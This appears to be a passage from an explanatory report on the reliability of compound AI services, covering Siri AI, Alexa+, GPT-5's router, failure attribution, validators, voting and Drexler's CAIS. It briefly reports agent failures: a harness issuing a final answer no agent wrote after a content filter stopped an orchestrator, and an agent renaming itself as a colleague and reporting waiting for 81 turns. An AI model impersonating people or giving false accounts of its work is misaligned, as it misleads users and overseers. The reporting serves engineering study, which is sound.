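Federighi attributed the delay to the first version's architecture. Apple had spent months extending that version to more app intents and improving its search, he said, but the architecture's limits kept it below the quality customers expected. Engineers were already working on a successor, which he called a "more homogeneous end-to-end architecture". He denied that Apple was starting over, because the first version was "sort of half" of the second. He said Apple was now extending the new design across all of Siri.

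Rockwell described a more drastic change in June 2026. In 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said the first version was an incremental addition that gave the original Siri tool calling. It worked but didn't provide the experience Apple wanted, he said, so the team "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt it. In both accounts, adding a language model to the old assistant was not enough. They differ on how much of the first version survived, possibly because Apple's plans changed during the year between them.

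Neither executive described a failed request in detail, so what limited quality is uncertain. One plausible explanation is the boundary between the old and new halves of the assistant. Suppose the old half moves calendar entries and the new half finds personal information. Ana's request "Move my three o'clock to Thursday and tell the others" then needs both, and some component has to divide it between them before either has identified "the others". Extending one design across the whole assistant removes that division, along with a second set of rules for deciding what a request means.

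Siri AI, the version that Apple released, still combines many separate components. By "end-to-end", Federighi did not mean a system that engineers train as a whole, like the direct speech translators described earlier.

### What Siri AI consists of

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* interprets the deal as Apple's withdrawal from an extremely expensive competition to build the most advanced models. Apple presented the result, Siri AI, in June. Apple (2026) describes it as an entirely new assistant that can use a user's personal information, what is on the screen and the web. Siri AI arrived with iOS 27, which Apple scheduled for 14 September according to MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026). Apple still called the assistant a beta, and users had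 to join a waiting list.

The table combines Apple's announcement with the explanation Federighi and his colleagues gave journalists, which 9to5Mac reproduces in *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*.

| Component | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and vision models | Turn speech into text, interpret the screen, speak the reply | On the device |
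| System Orchestrator | Coordinates the other components and contacts larger models when needed | On the device |
| Spotlight semantic index | Finds personal content such as emails and photos | On the device |
| App Toolbox | Provides actions inside apps | On the device |
| AFM Core and Core Advanced | Process some requests without a server | On the device |
| AFM Cloud | Processes harder requests quickly and cheaply | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
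| AFM Cloud Pro | Handles complex reasoning and tool use | Private Cloud Compute on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud |
| World Knowledge Service | Supplies current events and other public facts | Online |

Suppose Ana asks Siri, "Which restaurant did Priya recommend?" A speech recogniser first turns the question into text, according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that's profoundly more capable'* (2026). The System Orchestrator then builds the input for a language model and decides whether to use a model on the phone or a larger one on a server. The semantic index can find Priya's message, which Siri needs to answer the question. If Ana then asks for directions, the App Toolbox supplies the action.

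The System Orchestrator does much of the work of a harness and a router, while the language models interpret requests. Siri AI still transcribes speech first, so it can lose the same information as older assistants. Choosing between models adds another point of failure. If the Orchestrator mistakes a difficult request for an easy one, Ana gets the weaker model's answer.

Google has a large role in this, but only in the models and some of the servers. Federighi said that Apple uses none of Google's assistant and that Apple's knowledge service is not based on Google Search. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple refined most of the new models using the output of Google's Gemini models. He also said that Cloud Pro, which Apple uses for its most demanding work, is similar in quality to Gemini's best models. Apple made these claims about its own product to the press on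 the day it introduced Siri AI.

### Requests that it handles well

Reviewers found that the abilities Siri had been missing since 2024 now mostly exist. SlashGear's reviewer, who tested an early beta, asked deliberately vague questions, such as what the Japanese homework was. Siri found the conversation with the tutor and translated it. It also inferred from photographs when the reviewer had bought a particular keyboard. The reviewer reported "plenty of misfires", but requests succeeded more often than they failed, and Siri often worked out what the reviewer meant without asking.

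*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) describes a more informative example. While recording a video about an app called Blip, podfeet wanted to know whether she had ever donated to it. Siri found a completed reminder to make a donation and an email from July 2025 in which someone from Blip thanked her. The two came from different apps and supported each other. An assistant that sent the whole question to a single email skill or reminder skill would have found at most one of them.

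Siri AI can also carry out several dependent steps. In a test described in Tom's Guide's *Apple's Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+*, it had no trouble finding restaurants near Bryant Park in New York with at least four stars and lunch under $50, then drafting a message with each address and best dish. The technology journalist David Pogue ran 125 tests on the released version and called it life-changing. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agrees that it works and says it is "not perfect, but it's quite good".

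These reports are good evidence that Siri AI can do such things, but weak evidence of how often it succeeds. *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) logs one day's requests, including failures, but Pogue chose a hectic day to show the assistant's potential.

### Failures where components meet

Some failures may occur because a fact available in one component doesn't reach the answer. In BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, the reviewer asked whether a film was showing in cinemas. Siri replied that it wasn't playing at all, while Google's Gemini said that it wasn't playing in the reviewer's city but was playing in a neighbouring one, ten minutes' drive away. Siri may have searched only one city and treated the empty result as if it covered every cinema. A component that receives only an empty list has no way to determine whether the film is playing elsewhere. However,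 the reviewer couldn't observe the search, so a mistake by the language model would explain the answer equally well.

Search can also fail when the information is available. In TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*, the reviewer asked for the email with tickets for a show called *Hubris* in October. Siri didn't find it until the reviewer added that the show was at the Griffin. The new design helped Siri recover, because it connected the remark about the venue with the earlier request, but a less persistent user would have concluded that the email didn't exist.

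An answer that hides the failed search is worse. *These Are The 5 Most Annoying Things About iOS 27* (Adorno, 2026) includes Siri AI in its list. According to 24tv.ua's summary of that article, *5 самых раздражающих проблем iOS 27, на которые жалуются пользователи*, Siri could not recall a recent conversation about books and suggested random titles instead. People are most likely to ask because they have forgotten the conversation, so the random titles would look to them like a successful answer.

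Another reported fault is that a rebuilt assistant used a narrow component when it had a better one for the job. *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, summarises Macworld tests in which Siri AI had to deal with slang or colloquial text in images. By default, it passed the text to Apple's existing translation service instead of having the language model process it directly. The translations were worse, and users had to rephrase their requests. A translation service suits a menu or a street sign, but slang depends more on who is speaking and what came before, which a language model can take into account if it receives that information.

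Confirmations can fail too. BGR's reviewer dictated a message, and Siri asked whether to send it. The reviewer said "yes", but nothing happened. The Siri app's history showed the message with Cancel and Send buttons, so the reviewer wondered whether the assistant had required the word "send". That explanation is doubtful, because "yes" worked on the second attempt. A user can't tell whether such a fault lies in the speech recogniser, the model or the messaging program.

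Many other complaints concern context that the service never receives. Siri AI has to index a user's data before it can search it, which took a couple of days on an iPhone and over a week on an iPad for SlashGear's reviewer. Siri also couldn't use most of the reviewer's chats, which were outside Apple's Messages app. This gap may shrink, since developers of other apps can make their content available. Complex requests also failed for the reviewer on a poor connection, even when the information was on the device, apparently because Siri relied on a server to work out how to approach them. РБК-Україна adds that connection errors could reset the conversation, forcing users to supply the context again.

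The problem is greater in devices that depend on a phone. Tom's Guide cites an Engadget review of HomeView, Apple's home display, which found that Siri fell back on general knowledge when the owner's iPhone was out of range. Ana can tell something is wrong if she asks when her dentist's appointment is and hears general advice about check-ups, but if she asks what to cook for Priya, a general recipe sounds like a proper answer even though it ignores a message about an allergy.

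Rebuilding also broke things that used to work. The person who gave the Blip example relies on Siri during long walks and found it had become "very hit or miss" with iOS 27. Lebanon24's *5 مشكلات تواجه Siri AI الجديد من أبل*, which relays a September 2026 report by 9to5Mac, describes trouble with some traditional commands and cases where Siri couldn't find reminders, alarms or smart-home devices. Users could no longer ask about data in the Health app. An older assistant could do far less, but engineers had tested its common commands for years. A new design that answers difficult questions better is a clear improvement for everyone only if it also handles timers and lights as reliably as the old one.

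### Was it the architecture or the models?

Apple's executives mostly credit the new architecture for Siri's improvement, but Apple also replaced its language models, with Google's help, between the abandoned version and the released one. Subramanya said that every model in the new family was significantly better than its predecessor. TechRadar reports that the largest model on the phone grew from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, and MacRumors reports that Apple also rebuilt the search index. Any one of these changes could explain the improvement, or it may have required the combination.

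Apple could test the two main explanations by running the same requests through the old and new architectures, each with the old models and then with the new ones. If the new models did nearly as well in the old architecture as in the new one, Federighi's explanation for the delay would look weak. If they did badly in the old architecture, the boundaries inside the old assistant would be the more likely cause. The executives mentioned no such comparison when they explained the rebuild to journalists, and they had a reason to prefer the architectural explanation, because the alternative was that Apple's own models were not good enough.

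Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, offers some evidence that integration matters. He considers Apple's models inferior to its competitors' and can't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. He still finds it valuable because it is built into the device, has a record of the user's personal information and can act in the apps people already use. So a weaker model with access to the right facts can be more useful to Ana than a stronger one without them. This doesn't settle why Siri improved, because Viticci compares Apple's models with other companies' models rather than with Apple's earlier ones.

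Comparing success rates won't settle it either, because Walker's estimate of 70% for the first version and a reviewer's impression that Siri AI succeeds more often than not are based on different requests and standards. Taken literally, they wouldn't show an improvement, since 70% is also more often than not.

### Amazon's groups of specialists

Amazon faced the same problem with more outside services. The old Alexa's intents and slots were rigid, but engineers could test them because the same words nearly always produced the same call. A language model may write the same request differently each time, or name a lamp that doesn't exist. Some variation is fine in conversation, but it can make a command fail, because a program that controls a front door accepts only the lock's exact identifier.

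The number of connected services and devices makes this harder. Amazon says Alexa+ works with tens of thousands of them. A model that had to consider a description of every one for each request would be slow, and it could still pick the wrong tool. Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on the underlying AI, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that invented answers had to be "close to zero", and that it was difficult to act reliably, quickly and cheaply across so many services.

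Amazon's solution is to group the systems, programming interfaces and instructions for one kind of task, such as controlling a smart home or making reservations, into what it calls an "expert". When Ana asks for a table on Friday, Alexa+ can use an expert that contains the booking services and the rules for using them, so it chooses among a few functions instead of thousands. Alexa+ also selects a language model to suit the task from several, including Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Amazon kept the older idea of sending a request to a specialist, but now uses language models to interpret the request and coordinate the specialists.

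This arrangement works best when a request belongs to one group. "Book a table for Friday and turn the heating down while we're out" involves two, because the heating controls need the reservation time. The language model has to pass that time from one expert to the other, and it can drop or change it, as happened when the delegating agents turned a price limit into a rough target.

Prasad's "close to zero" was a goal, and it concerned only invented answers, not other kinds of failure. Independent reports about Alexa+ are mixed. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, wrote in late 2025 that Alexa+ had failed to run her coffee machine reliably since she upgraded, and gave a different excuse almost every time. She had a saved routine for this, so the assistant only had to recognise the request and start the routine. Her experience resembles the complaints about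 Siri's basic commands, and it suggests that flexible interpretation can make an assistant less reliable even when a request has one fixed meaning.

By late 2026, Alexa+ was ahead of Siri AI in one home test, in which Tom's Guide compared Amazon's Echo Show 8 with Apple's HomeView. Alexa+ could easily order a pizza through Uber Eats, while Siri only offered to make a phone call. This difference may reflect the available tools more than either company's language models, because an assistant can't place an order without a connection to a delivery service, however well it understands the request. Tom's Guide nevertheless treats it as a sign that Apple's assistant isn't smart enough. The pizza order is also a single success, and even many such demonstrations wouldn't show how often the assistant fails in a household that uses it every day.

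### When only the router failed

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 gave an unusually clear example of one component failing in a combined service. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for difficult ones, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and any explicit instruction, such as a request to think hard.

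Many users were disappointed with GPT-5 on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the next day that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had broken and was out of action for part of the day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He said OpenAI was also adjusting the point at which the router switched models. He didn't attribute the problem to the models themselves. Developers who called the reasoning model directly through OpenAI's programming interface didn't need the router.

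A hypothetical example shows how much damage such a fault can do. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and both models answer 95% of them correctly. The reasoning model answers 90% of the difficult ones correctly and the fast model 40%. If the router always chooses well, the service answers 94% of all questions correctly. If it sends everything to the fast model, that falls to 84%. Accuracy drops from 90% to 40% for people who ask only difficult questions and stays at 95% for those who ask only easy ones.

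The fault was also hard for users to diagnose. The fast model returned a fluent answer, with no sign that another model should have handled the question. Someone who had heard that GPT-5 was a major advance would naturally blame the model. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering, so that users could notice when a difficult question had gone to the fast model. His explanation probably doesn't account for every complaint, since many people also missed the style of the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI had an interest in blaming a temporary fault.

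## Which designs make combined services more reliable, and how is that measured?

OpenAI could blame its router for GPT-5's bad first day because the router had visibly stopped working. The cause of a failure is usually less obvious. Engineers know which requests went wrong, but several components might be responsible, and each possible remedy takes money or time. To choose a remedy, they need to know how often whole tasks succeed and how many of the failures each component causes.

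### Success once and success every time

The pass^k score from τ-bench, which counts a task only if all k attempts succeed, falls quickly as k grows when a service is inconsistent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, all eight attempts succeed with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Comparing a service's average success rate with its pass^8 score, the chance that it completes a task on all of eight attempts, separates random failures from predictable ones. A service with a 90% chance of success on every attempt averages 90% but has a pass^8 score of 43%. One that always fails the same tenth of its tasks and always completes the rest scores 90% on both.

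Real services fall between failing at random and always failing the same tasks. On E-Bench, Kimi-K3's average success rate was 73.8%. Its pass^3 score, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts, would be about 40% if it had the same chance of success on every task, and 73.8% if it always failed the same tasks and passed the rest. The actual score was 58.8%.

It takes many test runs to show that a service is highly reliable. A service that succeeds on 99% of requests has a 5% chance of handling 300 requests without a failure. Engineers therefore need about 300 runs without a failure before they can be fairly confident that a service does better than 99%, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. The test requests also have to resemble the ones that users will make.

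### Replacing one component's output with a perfect one

Whole-task scores don't show which component to improve, but engineers can find out by replacing one component's output with a correct version and running the rest of the service as usual. The earlier test with Qwen2.5-7B replaced the speech recogniser's output with perfect transcripts, and most of the failures remained.

Replacing components one at a time can underestimate what they cost together, as in this invented example:

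| Output replaced with a correct version | Tasks completed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| Transcript | 760 |
| Choice of action | 850 |
| Both | 950 |

The separate gains are 60 and 150 tasks, which add up to 210, but the joint gain is 250. In the other 40 tasks, both the transcript and the choice of action were wrong, so correcting only one of them did not fix the task. The remaining 50 failures have another cause, perhaps the calendar program.

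This method requires human work. Somebody can type out what Ana said, but a correct plan for her trip is harder to supply because several different plans may be right. A perfect output can also lower the score if a later component compensates for the old errors, as the cost agent did with the beam's length. A lower score is still useful in that case because it exposes the adjustment.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

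A team of agents can take more than a hundred steps in a single run, too many to correct one by one. Engineers would like a language model to read the log and identify the step that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. Their data set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by 127 agent teams trying to answer real-world questions.

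The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, assuming every later step is also correct. Testing this directly would mean correcting a step and rerunning the task from there, but three experts instead labeled the errors by reading the logs. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

An algorithm had designed most of the teams that produced the logs. The rest of the logs came from Magentic-One, a team that engineers had designed by hand. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The table averages results from runs in which GPT-4o received the correct answer to the original question and runs in which it didn't.

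| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of team, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. On the longest logs, all the methods had close to 0% accuracy for steps. OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models of the time, weren't consistently better. But all the methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, which is enough to decide which agent to work on, even if the diagnosis of a single run is unreliable.

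Newer models have improved on this only moderately. *ReCast* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, reading one step at a time, named the right step in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. A method described in *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, found the right step in 46.0% of the generated teams' runs and 29.1% of Magentic-One's. An engineer may not need the exact step, so *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also gives credit for near misses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, allowing a margin of five steps on either side raised the whole-log method's score on Magentic-One from 4.4% to 43.1%.

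The difficulty arises partly because later steps inherit an earlier mistake and can look worse than the step where it began, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In Ana's case, the calendar skill appears to be at fault for moving a Tuesday meeting by a week, but the recogniser caused the error.

The labels also have gaps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the text of the Who&When logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When's labels name an agent and a step, so a method can match the label and still miss what ended the run.

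Wang and colleagues also had the language model Claude trace 95 failed runs in full. Claude typically placed the original fault 18% of the way through a run. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, it placed the fault before the step the human experts had labelled.

An early fault can do a lot of damage, as in a run that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some program code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An engineer who looked only at the end of the log would see an agent that waits too long. A time limit would have ended the wait, but it would not have corrected the account name or sent the question to the right person.

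Fixing a failure requires knowing why it happened as well as where. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks models to explain why each faulty step went wrong and what the agent should have done instead.

### Agreed formats and checks on meaning

Few studies compare several remedies on one service. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, tested several on a service of six components, including a router, a search component and a language model. They sorted 150 incident reports into 23 types of failure, then caused each type deliberately, 100 times with each remedy and 100 times without.

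| Remedy | How it works | Reported effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed interface | Software rejects any message whose fields don't match an agreed type | 92% fewer failures at interfaces | 5–15 ms per interface |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether a value is in the expected range, or a reply addresses the request | Catches 81% of errors that pass a format check | 80–150 ms |
| Quality gate | Tests one component's output before the next uses it | Catches 73% of silent failures | 120 ms |
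| Circuit breaker | Stops calling a component after 5 failures in 30 seconds | A failure reaches 0.4 components instead of 3.8 | 30 seconds of fallback replies |
| Separate resources | Gives each component its own memory and quotas | A failure affects 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more peak memory |

These percentages should be read with caution, and Paul and Nandy themselves call them indicative. Of the 150 reports, 53 came from companies that Paul and Nandy keep anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. The tests used a single service built on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The faults came from the researchers' own catalogue, and other faults will occur in a new service.

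One incident that Paul and Nandy report can't have happened as they describe it. They write that a confidence threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 while passing from a Python program to a TypeScript program and back, failed a test for exact equality, and caused the service to drop 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 0.0000000000000001 apart. The two numbers differ by a tenth of that and round to the same stored value, so they would have passed the test. The test could have failed if it compared the numbers as text, but Paul and Nandy report a loss of precision. They also credit typed interfaces with preventing this incident, although a rule that the field must contain a number would accept either value.

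The mechanism behind typed interfaces is sound even if the 92% figure is uncertain. If the type for a meeting time includes a time zone, a bare "15:00" is rejected, and the engineers of both components find the ambiguity before Ana does. But type checks can't show whether a valid value is the right one. Making a field compulsory can even do harm, because it can lead a language model to invent a value, such as the number of guests in Ana's restaurant booking.

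Checks on meaning can catch more errors. In another of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a company's search index switched to a new embedding model while the component that handled queries kept the old one. Average similarity between queries and documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the service gave fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained. Paul and Nandy's quality gate, which required an average similarity of at least 0.62, would have stopped these answers immediately. But the same gate would have passed the canteen menu in the toy example with Ana's holiday form, because the menu scored 0.8 despite being the wrong document.

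A check also has to let correct results through. Suppose a service makes 50 errors in 1,000 requests, and a validator catches 81% of the errors but also stops 5% of the correct results. It stops about 40 wrong results and nearly 50 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a result is stopped. A second attempt takes little extra effort, but a refusal may leave the user without an answer.

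### Confidence that the next component can use

A component can pass on the probability that its answer is right. This takes less computation than passing on ranked alternatives, but the probability has to be well calibrated. In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) describes a calibration method for language models and tests it on 75,000 queries to a photo archive, from which a model had to extract details such as the camera and lens.

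For each word piece that a small model writes, the method takes the probability of the most likely choice and subtracts the probability of the second most likely. A small difference means the model was uncertain. The average difference is the score for the whole answer. The method then compares scores with actual errors on 22,500 labelled queries and fits a curve that converts any score into a probability of error. Queries whose probability of error is above a chosen threshold go to a larger, slower model.

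Calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error rates from 0.12 to 0.03. At an accuracy score of 0.91, combining the two models cost 31% less than sending everything to the larger one, which scored 0.932. Part of that saving comes from using two models rather than from calibration. The calibrated combination cost 10% less than one that reached the same accuracy with a threshold on an uncalibrated score.

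The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of labelled data. In Kotte's analysis, the guaranteed limit on the calibration error shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the limit takes eight times as many examples. Engineers also have to repeat the work when the model or the users' requests change. The results come from one private set of queries, and the method measures only the model's uncertainty about which word to write. If Ana has two meetings at three and the model receives only one of her calendars, it may write the wrong meeting's name with no sign of uncertainty.

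### What declining costs

A service can also use calibrated probabilities to decide when to decline a request. Suppose it would answer 850 of 1,000 requests correctly. It declines the 200 whose answers have the lowest probability of being correct, and these include 120 of the 150 errors. It then gets 770 of the remaining 800 right, or 96%, but withholds 80 answers that would have been right. Declining 200 requests at random would have left accuracy at about 85%, so the improvement depends on how well the probabilities distinguish errors from correct answers.

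To set the threshold, let e be the loss from a wrong answer and d the loss from declining. For a request with error probability q, declining is better if q × e > d, or q > d/e. Among the 200 declined requests, q averages 0.6, so declining them all is better than answering them all if the loss from a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times the loss from declining.

The same rule applies to asking the user a question, if the answer resolves the uncertainty. In the earlier example, a question took Ana five seconds and a wrong message took ten minutes to sort out, so asking saves time on average even when the chance of a mistake is only 1%. The assistant would have to ask before nearly every message. Engineers can avoid this by making mistakes quicker to fix, for instance by holding each message for a minute so that Ana can cancel it.

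Refusals accumulate in a chain just as errors do. For example, a chain could have five independent components that each behave like the service above, with a single refusal stopping the whole request.

| | Without declining | With declining |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that get a result | 100% | 33% |
| Right results, as a share of all requests | 44% | 27% |
| Wrong results, as a share of all requests | 56% | 6% |
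| Accuracy of the results given | 44% | 83% |

The chain that declines makes far fewer mistakes but leaves two-thirds of the requests unanswered. Someone has to deal with those, and reporting the 83% accuracy alone hides that work. Any accuracy figure for a service that can decline should come with the share of requests the service answers.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can correct errors without involving the user. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a system called MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

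MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves. Each call to a language model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns one move and the resulting position. The software repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these often come from faulty reasoning.

The effect of voting follows from a short calculation. Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. A sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones, for some j. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. The right answer therefore wins with probability

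pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, so the puzzle would be solved only 34% of the time. Raising the required lead to k = 4 would increase that to 99%. This lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap model without built-in reasoning, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

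This took more than three million calls to the model. The small steps are essential, because a call that gets one move right with probability p gets m moves right with probability only pᵐ, and the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with m. The errors also have to be fairly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run a few steps were unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

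The result shows that a long chain can be reliable even when its components aren't, as long as each step is small and software can correct it before the next begins. It doesn't show that voting would make a service that runs errands reliable. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps, and a short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle. Each position contains everything needed to choose the next move. Software can also count votes easily because it only has to check whether two moves are identical. That check wouldn't be enough for Ana's message, since two versions may differ in wording and both be fine.

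*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), by Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the agent company Lyzr, explains that simple majority voting requires independent errors and an input that determines a single correct output. Under those conditions, five answers that each have a 5% chance of being wrong give a wrong majority only about 0.12% of the time. If 4% of requests mislead every copy of the model, voting can't bring the error rate below 4%. And when a fact is missing from the input, the input no longer determines the output, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

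### Rules that software can check exactly

A formal checker tests a result against exact rules, so it doesn't need several answers to compare. After Ana's request, it could check that exactly one calendar entry changed, that every participant who had accepted got a message, and that the message and the entry give the same date. The programs that improved results so much on TravelPlanner were formal checkers.

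Getting components that depend on one another to agree can take considerable computation. Heng used a standard problem in which four programs design a supersonic business jet, and three of them need each other's results. Every value a program had used had to equal the value that another program now produced. In 86 cases, running the programs once or three times never met this requirement, and the resulting designs had wing structures sized for a lift that the aerodynamics no longer produced. Repeating the calculations until the values matched worked in all 86 cases, but took about nine times as much computation as a single pass.

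A sound checker also makes the system depend less on having a good model. If the checker refuses every action that breaks a rule, a weaker model leads to more refusals and slower progress, but not to more violations. This holds only for rules that someone has written down and facts available to the checker.

### A harness that holds the shared state

An ordinary check examines a single action when an agent proposes it. A state-holding harness also records what each agent read, what it changed and which results must remain true. Suppose Ana's agent finds that Priya is free on Thursday, but Priya accepts another meeting while the agent is drafting messages. The harness has recorded which version of Priya's calendar the agent read. When the agent tries to book the time, the harness detects that the version has changed, refuses the booking and makes the agent read the calendar again.

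In the telecom study, where Heng secretly undid some of the agents' changes, one group of agents had such a harness.

| Situation | No checks | Rule checks before each action | State-holding harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward after a silent undo | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Runs that acted on an outdated figure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs that broke a rule visible in the current records | 14 of 34 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 34 |

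After an undo, the harness notified the agent once that its change no longer held. The agent didn't have to act on the notice, but it redid the change in all 15 runs. In the last row, simple rule checks did just as well, so the extra record-keeping was unnecessary there.

The difference between 1.00 and 0.07 is too large to be due to chance, although it comes from only 15 runs per arrangement. Heng accepts that any program that kept checking whether the change still held would do equally well.

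Deciding what to record is the difficult part. An order that an agent places now may depend on a price it read five turns ago, so the harness has to track everything that influenced the action. Engineers must also choose the right quantity to track, and Heng's first attempt to enforce the TeamBench limit tracked the wrong one.

### When the missing thing is context

Several of these remedies check an output against a format, a rule or another output. They work when an error causes a mismatch. If the component never received the fact that determines the right answer, a wrong answer can pass all of these checks. The table applies each remedy to Ana's transcript error.

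| Remedy | Effect on the wrong "Tuesday" |
|---|---|
| Typed interface | None, because Tuesday is a valid date |
| Check on meaning | Might question moving a Tuesday meeting by exactly a week |
| Voting on the action | Probably none, because every copy starts from the same transcript |
| Formal checker | Confirms that the calendar and the messages agree on the wrong date |
| State-holding harness | Protects the wrong date from later changes |
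| Passing on confidence | Shows that "Thursday" scored almost as high |
| Asking Ana | Supplies the right day |

Declining would at least prevent the wrong move, if the low score reached the component that decides. Typed interfaces and harnesses can also help with missing context, but only by passing on a fact that some component already has. Here, a required field for the recogniser's score would have passed that score on.

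Agents may fail to use facts more often than they lack them. In the 95 failed runs that Claude traced for Wang and colleagues, 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Wang and colleagues judge that most of the errors could have been caught by an independent model that reads the unused evidence, or by software that checks an agent's beliefs against its surroundings. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. These findings rest on a language model's reading of old logs, and nobody reran the tasks with the remedies in place.

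Software can sometimes detect that a fact it needs is missing. In 50 of Heng's simulated purchasing projects, the company introduced a spending freeze that none of the recorded fields showed. Software that checked whether its fields were sufficient marked the question as unresolved in all 50 and approved nothing, so an engineer would know to add a field or ask someone. The check worked because Heng had included the freeze among the possible situations.

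## Must a general service have one component that understands the whole situation?

When software detects that its fields don't settle a question, someone still has to work out which fact is missing. Any service that handles unfamiliar requests needs a way to do this, and one option is a component that takes in the whole situation. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most detailed case that a service can be general without a single general agent in charge.

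### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that general ability can belong to a collection of services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, and large services use smaller ones. Developing a new service is itself a series of tasks: interpreting what people want, suggesting a design, building it, testing it and upgrading it after use. If AI systems can do all of these, they can create a new service when no existing one covers a request. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and counts it as general intelligence because it can keep extending its knowledge and abilities.

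He argued against the idea that advanced AI must be a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world and improves itself. He thinks people will probably build such agents unless someone prevents it, but that the benefits of general AI don't require them.

The report claims that fully developed CAIS would include a service that coordinates the others and gives users one seamless interface. Drexler defines "comprehensive" to mean "general", so he argues that anyone who thinks a single agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. But a definition can't show that the model is feasible. Somebody would still have to build the coordinating service, and many of the failures described so far arose in coordination.

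Drexler replies that a single agent would need the same coordination somewhere inside it: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." This is a good argument against treating the single agent as the simpler option, but it doesn't show that separate services can solve the coordination problem.

He does propose a way to match tasks to services, which is one part of coordination. Software would represent each task and each service as a long list of numbers, as a search component does with texts, and pick the service closest to the task. He pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. A task that no tile covers would go to a slower service that develops or trains a new service. Speed should not be an obstacle, since a search method from 2017 could already find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds.

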